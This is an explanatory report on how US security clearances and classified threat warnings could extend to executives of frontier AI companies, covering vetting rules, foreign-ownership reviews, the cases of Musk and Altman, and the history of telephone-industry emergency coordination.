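# Security clearances for technology company executives and the trust gap between government and industry on sensitive AI work

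## Secret information, clearances and why companies are briefed

A security clearance is a finding by the United States government that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Most holders are officials, members of the armed forces or employees of defence contractors. For decades, federal agencies have also briefed executives of private companies that run networks the country depends on, such as telephone carriers, power companies and satellite operators, and have given some of these executives clearances or one-day substitutes. The government must now decide whether to do the same for executives of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models.

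Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign service plans to copy the files of a frontier developer's newest model. The agency classifies its report because the details would reveal how it intercepts messages, and nobody at the company holds a clearance. An official may call the company and urge it to tighten its defences, but ordinarily may not explain who is behind the plan, how far it has got or why the agency believes it. The company's managers then have to decide whether to spend money, delay a release or cut off customers based on a warning they cannot examine. Via Satellite (2022) reported that Kevin Coggins, a Booz Allen Hamilton vice president and board member of the space industry's threat-sharing body, compared this to a neighbourhood watch in which the watchman can advise a neighbour to fit a better lock but cannot describe the threat.

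The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) provides the one legal exception. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to ineligible people if lives are in immediate danger or the defence of the country requires it. The agency must disclose as little as it can, to as few people as it can, and promptly report the disclosure to the office where the information originated. A bomb plot plainly qualifies, but the theft of a company's model is much less certain to, and a cautious official would have reason to read the exception narrowly.

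### What a clearance allows

The 2009 order still sets the rules for classification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, cites it as the source of the rules in a 2026 post, *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it concerns certain subjects, such as intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The official then chooses a level according to the harm a leak could do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

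Because of the condition about government ownership, the classification rules normally don't stop a developer from publishing what it finds about an intruder on its own servers. If an agency tells the developer about the same intruder in a classified briefing, the people who attend may not disclose what they heard there.

Agencies further divide their most closely held intelligence into compartments, and call it sensitive compartmented information (SCI). A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to any compartment, and each one requires separate approval. People read and discuss SCI in an accredited room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Heads of the main security departments may also create special access programmes, which have stricter entry rules and few participants, when the threat to particular information is exceptional. Intelligence about foreign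 hackers often comes from intercepted communications, the kind of material compartments protect, so an executive with only a Secret clearance might hear little of use.

A clearance, even at the right level, only makes its holder eligible for access to secret information. According to an official booklet reposted by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, new holders have met "the first of three requirements". They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. The Obama administration defined need to know as a determination, made within the executive branch, that a person requires specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". The agency therefore decides what a holder may see, and a company executive with a clearance could go for years without receiving any classified information.

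The wording does not quite fit private companies, since a chief executive who protects the firm's own servers is not obviously assisting a governmental function. However, the order allows agencies to share classified information with private firms that form part of the nation's critical infrastructure, provided the individuals receiving it meet the usual conditions. Intelligence officials have interpreted the need-to-know requirement broadly at least once. According to Coggins in Via Satellite, they told satellite executives in 2022 that operating in space gave them a need to know, with or without government contracts.

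The remaining requirement, a nondisclosure agreement, has the largest effect on a company's daily work. People who sign the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312) promise never to pass classified information to anyone unless they have officially verified that the recipient is authorised or have written permission from the responsible agency. The promise lasts for life unless the government releases them in writing. Signers who break it can lose their clearance and job, and may be committing a crime. The agreement preserves legal protections for reporting wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but it contains no exception for colleagues. For example, a cleared chief executive could order engineers to replace every password in a data centre, but could not tell an uncleared head of security which intruder prompted the order.

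### Why clear officers as well as security staff

A company could avoid some of that awkwardness by having only its head of security and a few engineers cleared, since they know what to do with a technical warning. The argument for clearing officers too is that they have more authority. A security director can repair a flaw, but usually cannot commit a large unplanned sum, withdraw a product from sale or postpone a long-planned launch. A chief executive can, and is more likely to do so after hearing the evidence directly than after a subordinate reports that secret evidence exists. Government officials had this in mind when they gave technology executives one-day clearances for briefings on cyberweapons. They hoped the executives would go home and order repairs, Michigan Public (2012) reported.

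The other argument for clearances is speed. In an emergency, the government may need a company to decide within hours whether to do something, such as shut down a service that attackers are using. Vetting takes far longer, so a clearance is useful only if the company's officer already has it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a think tank, therefore recommended clearing selected people in the private sector before a crisis. FDD also noted in its memo that officers owe legal duties to their company and its owners, which can conflict with what the government wants. A clearance gives an officer more information for handling such a conflict, but the officer still owes those duties.

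The fullest official support for clearing company people comes from the President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), whose members are senior figures from industry and from state and local government. *Securing Cyber Assets* (September 2017), which the council drafted that year as the *National Infrastructure Advisory Council Report on Cybersecurity*, drew on interviews with 38 experts and a review of hundreds of studies. It called for Top Secret clearances with SCI access for at least two key people at every organisation running the most critical systems, and for cleared people to be able to reach a SCIF within an hour of a major incident. The council found that a clearance could then take more than a year and that some company staff had to fly to Washington to hear a briefing in person.

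This is good evidence that companies wanted more cleared people, although it comes from a body whose members would probably benefit. It is weaker evidence for clearing company officers in particular, because NIAC asked for "key personnel" and did not specify chief executives. NIAC did stress that senior executives can set priorities and apply resources, but only in a separate recommendation about a proposed joint task force. NIAC's minimum of two people suggests a sensible arrangement, in which a company clears one person who can give the order and another who understands the technical details, so that they can at least discuss the information with each other.

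The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, already lets contractors seek clearances for a few managers who supervise classified work without doing it themselves. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Policy on Submittal of Applications for Access* caps the number at two people per contract or 2 percent of the clearances the contract requires, whichever is more. The policy doesn't help companies that have no contract requiring clearances.

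### Warnings that need no clearance

Critics of this approach think a company can usually block an attack without knowing which spy or satellite supplied the facts. It needs to know which software flaw the attackers use, or which internet addresses they work from. If an agency can separate these facts from their source, it can warn everyone at risk without clearing anyone.

The standard tool for this is the tearline, a version of an intelligence report that gives its substance without revealing sources and methods, so that agencies can share it at a lower classification or none. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive still on its list of *Intelligence Community Directives*, sets the rules. An agency should generally answer another agency's request for a tearline within seven days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Agencies must issue an unclassified tearline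 with any unevaluated report that identifies a specific American target or method of attack, and must label the source's credibility. In principle, the company in the invented case should therefore get a usable warning quickly.

The directive's exceptions are broad, though. Agencies may leave counterintelligence information, SCI and anything that would identify a source out of a tearline. A foreign service's plan to steal from an American company is almost by definition a counterintelligence matter, and the report of it may well be SCI. An agency that wanted to tell a frontier developer little could therefore use the directive to justify doing so.

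NIAC found that the way the government divides its work was another obstacle. Intelligence agencies have the authority to declassify what they collect, but have not historically treated private businesses as customers for it. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for warning companies, but often does not own the information and must ask another agency to release it. The council therefore wanted both faster declassification and more clearances.

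The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has become more open with companies. In 2020 it opened an unclassified centre where they can swap information with it about hackers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hush-Hush NSA Lifts Veil on How Businesses Help Fight Hacks* (2021). Defense Daily's *NSA To Share More Unclassified Information On Cyber Threats* also describes the agency trying to release more to industry. The NSA has its own reasons to be more open, because the law bars it from entering American networks and it depends on companies to tell it what is happening inside them. Their engineers can talk more freely in a room that requires no clearance.

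The number of people who would need clearances also supports the critics' case. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, considered a classified network, like the one that already serves defence contractors, for sending threat intelligence to operators of critical infrastructure. It warned that this would require a massive expansion of the cleared population, then some five million Americans by its count. Even then, many potential victims would be outside the network.

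The 2022 satellite briefing shows how much that can matter. Russian military hackers had disabled much of satellite company Viasat's KA-SAT network at the start of the invasion of Ukraine. American intelligence officials then gave a classified briefing to members of the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the industry body on whose board Coggins sat. But researchers at Sentinel Labs found that the malware used in the attack was general-purpose and reusable, so it could threaten many organisations outside the space industry. "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry," Niv David, a cybersecurity director at Ericsson, told a conference panel that Via Satellite covered.

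Many of the executives at that briefing had no clearance. Officials admitted them through a one-day read-in, which is temporary permission for an uncleared person to hear a particular classified briefing. Coggins called the step unprecedented, but Michigan Public had described one-day, top-secret clearances for technology executives ten years earlier. The terms for such permission vary. The satellite executives had "one time read-ons", while ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020) lists "one-time access" among the kinds of temporary permission. "One-time access" can mislead, because a government training course from USALearning uses it for government staff who already have some eligibility and briefly need access one level higher.

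A read-in avoids the long wait for vetting and lets an executive hear more than a tearline would contain. However, the access is temporary. If the threat changes the following week, the agency must arrange another briefing, and the executive has no standing permission to call with classified questions. The executive must still keep the information secret after the access ends, because signing a nondisclosure agreement is a condition of receiving it.

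For routine cyberattacks, the critics seem to have the stronger case, because an unclassified list of technical details reaches more of the people who can use it. Clearances look more valuable when the government wants a company to do something expensive. An engineer can act at little expense on a tearline, which may be labeled "potentially credible". A chief executive deciding whether to cancel a product launch will want to know why the agency believes its source. The directive instructs agencies to include what context they can about this without revealing the source or method, but the most persuasive details may be the ones that would reveal them.

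### The trust gap

An officer is also more likely to believe a warning if they trust whoever gives it. The trust gap is the distrust between defence or intelligence agencies and technology companies over motives, methods and the use of the technology. It has three parts, which a clearance affects to different degrees.

Clearances directly address only the part of the trust gap that comes from missing information. NIAC found that businesses that could act at once to protect critical systems are often among the last to know of a threat. Such a company cannot easily tell a grave warning from a routine one. A clearance lets a company officer learn what the government knows, but the government also lacks information about what is happening inside the company, and a clearance does not provide it.

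Clashing working habits are harder to fix. Security engineers publish the details of an attack quickly because the next victim may be running the same software, but intelligence officers hold details back because an adversary can learn from them how he was caught. Companies also have their own secrets. Erin Miller, who ran the space industry's information-sharing centre, told Via Satellite that members share news of a break-in only because they control how far it travels. Bruce Chesley, a former Boeing executive on the same panel, thought a modest change of culture would be enough, mostly getting the two communities to talk. Giving an executive a clearance may help with that at the top of a company but make things worse lower down, where staff receive orders that their chief executive cannot explain.

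The third part is disagreement over which uses of the technology are acceptable. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made it policy to work with the private sector on hardening computer systems against outside threats. That same month he issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. A developer might welcome the government's warnings about foreign spies and still refuse to supply a model for a use it thinks wrong. Sharing more secrets would not settle that dispute, because the two sides could agree on every fact. An officer who learned in a SCIF how an agency used the company's model might become more opposed to that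 use and be unable to explain why to the staff.

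## How a company and its chief executive are cleared, with the cases of Musk and Altman

Neither individuals nor companies can apply for a security clearance themselves. An executive of a private firm normally gets one through the firm, which must be sponsored by a government agency or by a contractor that already does classified work. The government then decides whether the company may have access to classified information, and vets its leaders as part of that decision. The one-day read-ins for satellite executives skipped most of this process, but an executive who wants lasting access has to go through it.

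The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the vetting for security clearances, both for companies and for people. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It applies the industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Sponsorship and the facility clearance

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, neither a contractor nor its employees may see classified information until the government has found the company eligible. This finding is usually called a facility clearance, which is misleading because the government is assessing who owns and runs the company. It decides separately whether the company may store classified information on its premises. *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation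 (FAST) Study Report* (2026), written by the non-profit research organisation MITRE under a defence contract, recommends dropping the name because it confuses newcomers.

The sponsor has to show that the company needs classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. It can do this as early as the bidding stage if bidders need access to that information to take part. The company must also operate in the United States under American law, have a record of honest dealing and be free of serious foreign control. The process is designed for companies that are selling something, so it is a poor fit for a developer that only wants to hear about threats to its own servers. The rule separately covers a Department of Homeland Security programme for critical infrastructure, but a developer would first have to get into that programme.

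DCSA then looks at the key management personnel, the officers and directors who must hold clearances or accept formal exclusion from classified information. People in three posts cannot be permanently excluded: the senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the business and is usually the chief executive; the facility security officer, who runs security day to day; and the official responsible for insider threats. One person may hold more than one of these posts. The company can therefore lose its eligibility if its chief executive fails vetting, unless someone else takes over as senior management official.

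For everyone else on the list, DCSA decides who needs a clearance. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article for a recruitment site, the list includes anyone with direct or indirect power over the company's management, so an investor who can veto board decisions may belong on it. If DCSA agrees that someone on the list doesn't need a clearance, the board passes a resolution excluding them from all classified information given to the company. When a company changes its chief executive, the board can temporarily exclude the new one in the same way, provided that a cleared employee can carry out the chief executive's security duties in the meantime.

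### Foreign investors

Foreign money causes many of the worst delays. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power, used or unused, to steer its management in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. Companies disclose their foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and contracts on a form called the SF 328. One question covers agreements of any kind with foreign persons. Contractors complained that answering it takes months of internal work on irrelevant commercial deals. They raised this with the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee, which brings officials and companies together, according to its minutes (NISPPAC 2026).

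The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has. If the investor owns shares but cannot appoint a director, a board resolution barring it from classified information may be enough. If it has a board seat but no effective control, the usual remedy is a security control agreement, under which cleared American directors oversee the company's security. A foreign owner that controls the company can still have a say in the business under a stricter special security agreement, but the company may then need further government approval for access to the most sensitive categories, including Top Secret. The strictest remedy is a voting trust or proxy agreement, which transfers the owner's votes to cleared American citizens and leaves the owner with little more than the profits.

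A company can also put its government business into a separate subsidiary, an option that Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* recommends considering early. DCSA processes the parent and subsidiary separately and may decide that the parent does not need a clearance. This is sensible for a company that sells to the Pentagon, but much less useful for emergency warnings, because the people who control the parent's main AI models may then lack clearances.

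MITRE found that the review and remedy for foreign ownership commonly take 40 weeks or more. It says its report draws on the experience of 6,734 companies, but nearly all of these are customers of security firms or members of trade groups that answered for them. MITRE heard directly from 105 organisations, all of which have an interest in a lighter process. The estimate is still the best available, and DCSA's plans suggest that it agrees the process is too slow. In June, DCSA (2026) set targets of vetting 90 percent of companies, including their foreign ties, within 14 days of receiving a package, and putting any remedy in place within 45 days on average. These are goals for the next two years, and the agency has not yet reported results.

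### The chief executive's file

Next, the chief executive fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire for people who will hold sensitive positions. It asks where they have lived and worked over roughly the past ten years, and whether they have used illegal drugs or travelled abroad in the past seven. It also asks about close contacts abroad, foreign business interests and dealings with foreign governments. Knowingly lying on it is a crime. The founder of a large AI company may have much more to report than an engineer would, including investors, suppliers and heads of government on several continents, and may honestly forget some of them.

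Investigators check the answers against police, credit and other records, and interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether to grant eligibility under the guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, an ODNI directive that took effect in 2017. The thirteen guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, personal conduct, debts, drugs and the handling of protected information. Each lists facts that raise concern and facts that ease it. A foreign business interest, for instance, matters less if it is too small or routine to turn the applicant against American interests. Adjudicators consider the person's whole life, and must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

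Adjudicators have the least discretion over drug use. A law known as the Bond Amendment bars agencies from granting or renewing a clearance for anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully. For past use, adjudicators exercise judgement, considering how long ago and how often it occurred. Marijuana use still matters even where state law permits it, because marijuana is a controlled substance under federal law.

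Outright refusals are rare. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told NISPPAC that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure probably makes the process look more lenient than it is, because it excludes people whose lawyers or employers steered them away from applying. Applicants from industry who face refusal receive a written statement of reasons and can answer it before an administrative judge. Russell-Hunter's office reviewed 1,024 of these statements in a year and rejected 90 as legally or factually wrong. Courts rarely intervene. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the decision belongs to the executive branch.

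Cleared people used to face a fresh investigation every few years. DCSA stopped offering these in nearly all cases at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), written by the officials who oversee vetting reform. Automated checks, called continuous vetting, now look for arrests, debts and other changes. ExecutiveGov reports that 948,000 people in industry are enrolled and ClearanceJobs reports 984,000, apparently for the same figure, so one of them may have swapped two digits. Companies complain that an unresolved alert can stop someone from joining a new secret programme and that there is no deadline for resolving it.

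All cleared contractor staff must also report certain foreign contacts and foreign travel, under a rule in the Federal Register (2020) that extended a government-wide reporting directive to them. This is simple enough for someone who goes abroad once a year, but it becomes a constant task for an executive who meets foreign officials every month, and the company needs staff who are willing to press the executive for details.

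### How long vetting takes

The latest average times for company staff, in days, come from a DCSA presentation to NISPPAC that ClearanceJobs reported. They cover all cases for a first clearance.

| Level | Opening the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

These figures are higher than those in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), which in March gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. The earlier figures left out the slowest tenth of cases, so comparing the two sets doesn't show whether the process has slowed, or by how much. The new method, which includes those cases, is more useful here because a founder with investors in three countries is likely to be among them.

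DCSA cut its open investigations from about 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The number then rose to about 121,000 in the quarter that ended in June, partly because continuous vetting generates follow-up work. Completing old investigations also sent more cases to adjudicators, who by March had a backlog of 3,000 cases at the Top Secret tier and 9,000 at the Secret tier. This backlog helps explain why a Top Secret applicant now waits longer for the decision than for the investigation.

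Many people can start work sooner on a preliminary determination, a quick check of the most informative records. For high-risk positions across government, this took 24 days in the latest quarter. Clearing chief executives this way would help greatly in an emergency, but the check is designed for simple files, and an official who sees extensive foreign business in an executive's file has good reason to wait for the full investigation.

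The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The official numbers need some caution, because GAO also cited a review of seven organisations by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, which found that several did not record their processing times accurately. Nobody publishes an average time for facility clearances. According to Jones, DCSA receives 1,500 to 1,700 company packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. It issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025 and had 247 cases pending.

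The delays do provide some protection. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports more than 800 security violations in fiscal year 2025 at cleared companies, which had already passed vetting, along with over 1,000 weaknesses that remained open. If an agency cleared firms faster without inspecting them more, there would probably be more violations. Foreign intelligence services also have a strong incentive to invest in an American start-up that is about to receive secrets.

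### Somewhere to read

Even a cleared executive must read compartmented intelligence in a SCIF, a room with alarms, controlled doors and walls that muffle speech, where personal phones are banned. The room may also need shielding against the faint signals that computers and cables give off. Industry members told NISPPAC that a new government tool for assessing the risk from these signals was on course to rate every case as high, which would force companies to do expensive rebuilding. They also said that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months.

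MITRE found that accreditation of secure rooms was unpredictable and that agencies often would not accept or share each other's rooms, so companies built duplicates. It recommended a register of all accredited space and more government reading rooms that companies can use. Congress has set up a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities do secret work on a specialist provider's premises and systems. Jeff Spinnanger, a Pentagon official, told the committee that such services would resolve up to 70 percent of the problems MITRE had raised. That sounds optimistic, since renting a room does not address concerns about foreign investors or the reluctance of sponsors.

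Shared SCIFs seem a better investment than private ones for warning AI developers. A chief executive who receives a classified briefing four times a year does not need a private SCIF, but does need one within driving distance that is available at any hour. Jones, citing GAO, reports that roughly 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40 percent of the total, already keep no classified material on site.

### A start-up with no classified contract

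Larkfield is a hypothetical company whose AI software finds flaws in computer code. Its chief executive is American. Her co-founder, the chief scientist, is a Canadian citizen who owns 30 percent of the shares. A fund in Singapore owns another 15 percent and has a seat on the board. Larkfield has no classified contract.

On 5 January 2026 an intelligence official calls Larkfield's chief executive to say he has a classified warning for her company. She asks how to get a clearance and learns she cannot apply for one. An Air Force office is testing Larkfield's software, but only on unclassified code, so the office cannot truthfully say the company needs access to classified information. She looks for classified work instead, but the agencies that have it describe it in classified documents, which she cannot read without a clearance.

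Small companies complain that they need a contract to get a clearance and a clearance to win a contract. Companies can bid without a clearance when the invitation is unclassified, and the rule lets an agency sponsor a bidder for a clearance before a contract is signed. But MITRE found that contracting agencies were often unwilling to sponsor companies or did not know how.

A large defence contractor wants Larkfield's software for a classified bid and asks DCSA to process the company. DCSA accepts the request on Monday 15 June. Larkfield has 20 calendar days, until Sunday 5 July, to supply its ownership charts and other papers. It must submit requests for investigations of its managers, with fingerprints, by 30 July. Unlike most companies, Larkfield gets everything right the first time.

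DCSA then examines the company's ownership. The industrial security rule treats anyone who is not an American citizen or national as a foreign interest, so the co-founder's shares count together with the fund's, making the California company 45 percent foreign-owned on paper. The co-founder can keep his job if DCSA agrees and the board formally excludes him from classified information. If the intelligence official's warning concerned software the co-founder wrote, his colleagues could not discuss the classified part with him. Many AI companies would have the same difficulty because they employ large numbers of foreign researchers.

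The fund's board seat also requires a security control agreement. If that takes the 40 weeks MITRE describes, counting from 5 July, DCSA will finish around 11 April 2027. If the chief executive's Top Secret clearance takes the current average time, it will be granted around 30 March. An interim facility clearance might have covered the wait, but Jones notes that DCSA's handbook doesn't allow one while foreign ownership is unresolved. If DCSA had met its new targets, it could have resolved the foreign ownership issue by early September 2026.

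The large contractor cannot wait until April, so in December it replaces Larkfield with a company that already has a clearance, and wins the contract. The rules allow DCSA to keep processing Larkfield for a later bid, but Larkfield has to find one. The warning would be more than a year old by the time Larkfield's chief executive could hear it.

A one-day read-in would have solved her immediate problem in January, and an unclassified tearline might have too. Her case is therefore a poor argument for putting every AI start-up through the full process. It does suggest that the government should choose which companies it wants to be able to warn, and sponsor them for that purpose, because the contracting system selects companies for other reasons.

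### Elon Musk

Musk founded the AI developer xAI and leads SpaceX, which launches satellites for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He has said on his social network X that he has held a Top Secret clearance for years. The dispute about him is over how well he kept to its conditions and whether he should have access to anything higher.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Musk had waited years for the clearance after he smoked marijuana on a podcast in 2018. According to the paper, SpaceX's lawyers later advised the company's executives not to seek a higher level for him. A new application would have meant questions about his drug use and foreign contacts, and the lawyers feared he might lose the clearance he already had. SpaceX could manage without applying because its engineers can get approval for secret projects that their chief executive may not know about.

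In the same week, The New York Times reported, citing internal documents and people familiar with the company, that Musk and SpaceX had repeatedly failed to meet their reporting duties, including by allegedly leaving out some details of his meetings with foreign leaders. The paper said that three Pentagon offices, including the inspector general and the Air Force, had opened reviews, and that the Air Force had recently denied him a high level of access because of security concerns. Neither newspaper accused him of leaking classified information.

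Musk responded on X that "deep state traitors" were using the press to attack him. His lawyer, Alex Spiro, had told the Journal earlier in 2024 that SpaceX tested Musk for drugs regularly and at random, and that he had never failed a test. Musk has also said that he agreed to three years of random testing at NASA's request after the podcast, and that the tests found nothing. If that is right, he can answer the drug concern better than most applicants could, but the tests don't address the alleged gaps in his reports on foreign contacts.

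The Times also sued DCSA under the Freedom of Information Act for a list of Musk's clearances. The agency argued that releasing it would invade his privacy. In 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan, Denise Cote, ruled for the newspaper. Such cases may worry chief executives, because vetting depends on applicants telling the government things they would tell nobody else. But a list of clearances is far less personal than a completed SF-86, and Musk had already talked about his clearance in public.

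The Musk reports are serious journalism, but they rely heavily on unnamed people, and a review does not by itself establish wrongdoing. The safest conclusion is that the clearance system depends on self-reporting, and that a company's security staff are poorly placed to enforce that duty against someone who can fire them.

### Sam Altman

Candour is a bigger issue in the case of Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, with a headline about whether he could be trusted. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised its account of memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Farrow and Marantz described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

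Those are accusations by colleagues, and a clearance adjudicator would have to test them. Sutskever and Amodei both went on to found rival companies. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the events and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Under the personal conduct guideline, an adjudicator would care most about whether a person had deceived an employer or the government about something important, and whether he was honest during the vetting, but might give a boardroom quarrel a little weight or none.

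Altman's business abroad would take longer to assess. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an interview for the legal site Lawfare, discusses how Altman sells OpenAI's products to world leaders as well as investors. None of this is improper for a chief executive, and Washington has encouraged some of it. But an adjudicator would first ask an ordinary applicant about regular dealings with a foreign government that also finances the applicant's employer.

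### Whether the government can refuse a founder

The guidelines treat foreign ties as a possible source of pressure. For example, a foreign security service could threaten an employee's brother who lives in its capital. By contrast, a foreign government could offer Musk or Altman a factory site or billions of dollars in investment, and they negotiate such deals as part of their jobs. The guidelines are broad enough to cover these offers because they include conflicts of interest as well as blackmail. But they do not account for scale. Almost every founder of a global company would raise the listed concerns, so the guidelines do little to identify the risky ones.

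Refusing a clearance does not work well either. An employer can replace an engineer who fails vetting. A founder who fails can accept formal exclusion and have a cleared deputy run the secret work, but he still sets the deputy's budget and can dismiss him. The government already imposes outside directors and proxy agreements on foreign investors who have power over a company but no right to its secrets. It could ask an American founder to accept something similar, but few would agree willingly, and a company with plenty of private customers could give up classified work.

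The government clearly has the legal power to refuse a clearance, as *Egan* confirms. The reports about Musk suggest that it can also refuse in practice, at least for higher levels of access. If the Times was right, the Air Force turned him down while his company kept launching military satellites. Taking away a clearance he already has would be harder. Doing so could invalidate SpaceX's facility clearance, and a company in that position may not receive new classified contracts and can continue existing ones only if the agency concerned agrees. The Pentagon could avoid that result by accepting another officer in the required post. Otherwise it would harm itself, because SpaceX has few competitors. The Journal reported that after Musk and President Trump fell out in 2025, officials reviewed SpaceX's federal contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel.

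Dependence also affects the earlier stages, though less visibly. An adjudicator who knows that a company launches the country's spy satellites may judge its founder's file more leniently, or leave it open for years. The opposite danger is that clearances become a way to reward friends. Contractors told NISPPAC in March 2026 that they had received no guidance on presidential orders, some dating from January 2025, that stripped clearances from former intelligence officials who sit on company boards. An executive who expects to keep a clearance only while he pleases the White House has less reason to build a working relationship around it.

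When the government buys rockets, it can usually deal with a founder's cleared staff instead of the founder. But if it has to warn an AI company about an emergency, it may need the founder's own authority to take a popular model offline. If officials had refused him a clearance, they would have to arrange a one-day read-in, use the emergency exception in the 2009 order, or ask him to act without telling him why.

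## Telephone company executives and emergency planning since 1982

The government has planned for emergencies with the heads of telephone companies since 1982. Before then it could usually turn to one company, AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone network. Officials had come to regard that network as essential for deterring a Soviet nuclear attack and recovering from one. In January 1982, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, so the government stood to lose its single point of contact.

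President Reagan responded by creating the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). Executive Order 12382, issued that September, limited the committee to 30 members, whom the president would appoint for their knowledge of telecommunications and who would represent parts of the industry (White House, 1982). The membership clause does not require members to be chief executives, but chief executives filled the seats, according to *Exploring Solutions for Communications Reliability*, an official report by the National Communications System (NCS) on fiscal year 2001. The NCS, whose staff supported the committee, was a group of federal agencies that President Kennedy had brought together in 1963, after poor communications hampered decisions during the Cuban missile crisis.

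NSTAC advised the president but did not handle emergencies itself. In May 1983 it recommended a joint centre where company and government staff would do so together. The National Coordinating Center (NCC) opened on 3 January 1984, two days after the break-up of AT&T took effect, and Reagan gave it a formal legal basis in April with Executive Order 12472. The plan required competitors to cooperate, which might have broken antitrust law, but William Baxter, the Justice Department official who had negotiated the break-up, wrote in June 1983 that he saw no significant problem.

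### Who sat where

The chief executives on NSTAC dealt with policy and left most of the details to their staff. For example, they asked for a review of the NCC during a conference call in October 2004. A task force under James Bean of Verizon spent more than a year on it, and NSTAC (2006) sent the result to the president. That review is the best description of how the centre worked, although most task force members came from companies that wanted more from the government.

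The government chose which companies joined the NCC. Some had representatives who worked at the centre, while others took part remotely or came in when needed. Each representative had a direct line to the company's own operations centre and could check the state of its network. A government employee managed the NCC, and the companies elected a chair and vice chair from among themselves. Everyone met weekly, and those involved in responding to an emergency met daily while it lasted. Nextgov's *NCS holds emergency nets* (2001) reported that the centre occupied the lower levels of a defence agency's headquarters in Arlington, Virginia.

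Clearances determined how much government information a company's staff could hear. The NCC included the CIA and the NSA, and government staff there could share classified material on threats and weaknesses. NSTAC wrote that companies needed "the proper clearances" to receive the terrorism intelligence they wanted. A representative without a clearance could still take a repair request, report damage and ask for help. The arrangement therefore separated hearing secret warnings from acting quickly in an emergency, two jobs that proposals for AI companies often combine.

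### How a repair request travelled

Suppose a storm cuts a line that a Federal Reserve office uses to move money between banks. The office needs a priority level for the line under the Telecommunications Service Priority programme, which operates under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules. Ideally, the NCS assigns this level before the storm. Afterwards, government staff at the NCC tell the carrier's representative which lines matter most. The representative calls the carrier's operations centre, which sends a crew to the Federal Reserve's line before it sends crews to ordinary customers' lines.

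The crew may then find that police have closed the road, or it may run out of fuel for its generator. The representative can ask a government colleague in the same room to sort out either problem, and reports back when the line is working. Under the national response plan of 2004, if two agencies wanted the same crew first and officials in the field could not settle the dispute, it went to the NCC, which would take it to a board under the White House science office.

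The companies contributed staff time without payment, knowledge of their networks and reports of damage. In return they got help with access, fuel and security, the use of a watch desk, and some information about threats. Many thought they gave more than they received. In a survey for the 2006 review, members overwhelmingly expected more information from the government, and the review cited a separate finding that threat reports from the Department of Homeland Security were too vague for recipients' needs. The companies still had this complaint after sharing an office with intelligence agencies for 22 years, and NIAC recorded the same one in 2017.

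### The response to 11 September 2001

The attacks on the World Trade Center destroyed a large telephone switch and nearly a dozen mobile phone antenna sites in lower Manhattan. They also damaged Verizon's switching centre at 140 West Street and the fibre-optic cables under the site. The National Academies' *Summary and Findings* concluded that communications were seriously affected only in New York and a few regions that depended on it. But so many people in New York and Washington tried to call at once that the networks became almost useless.

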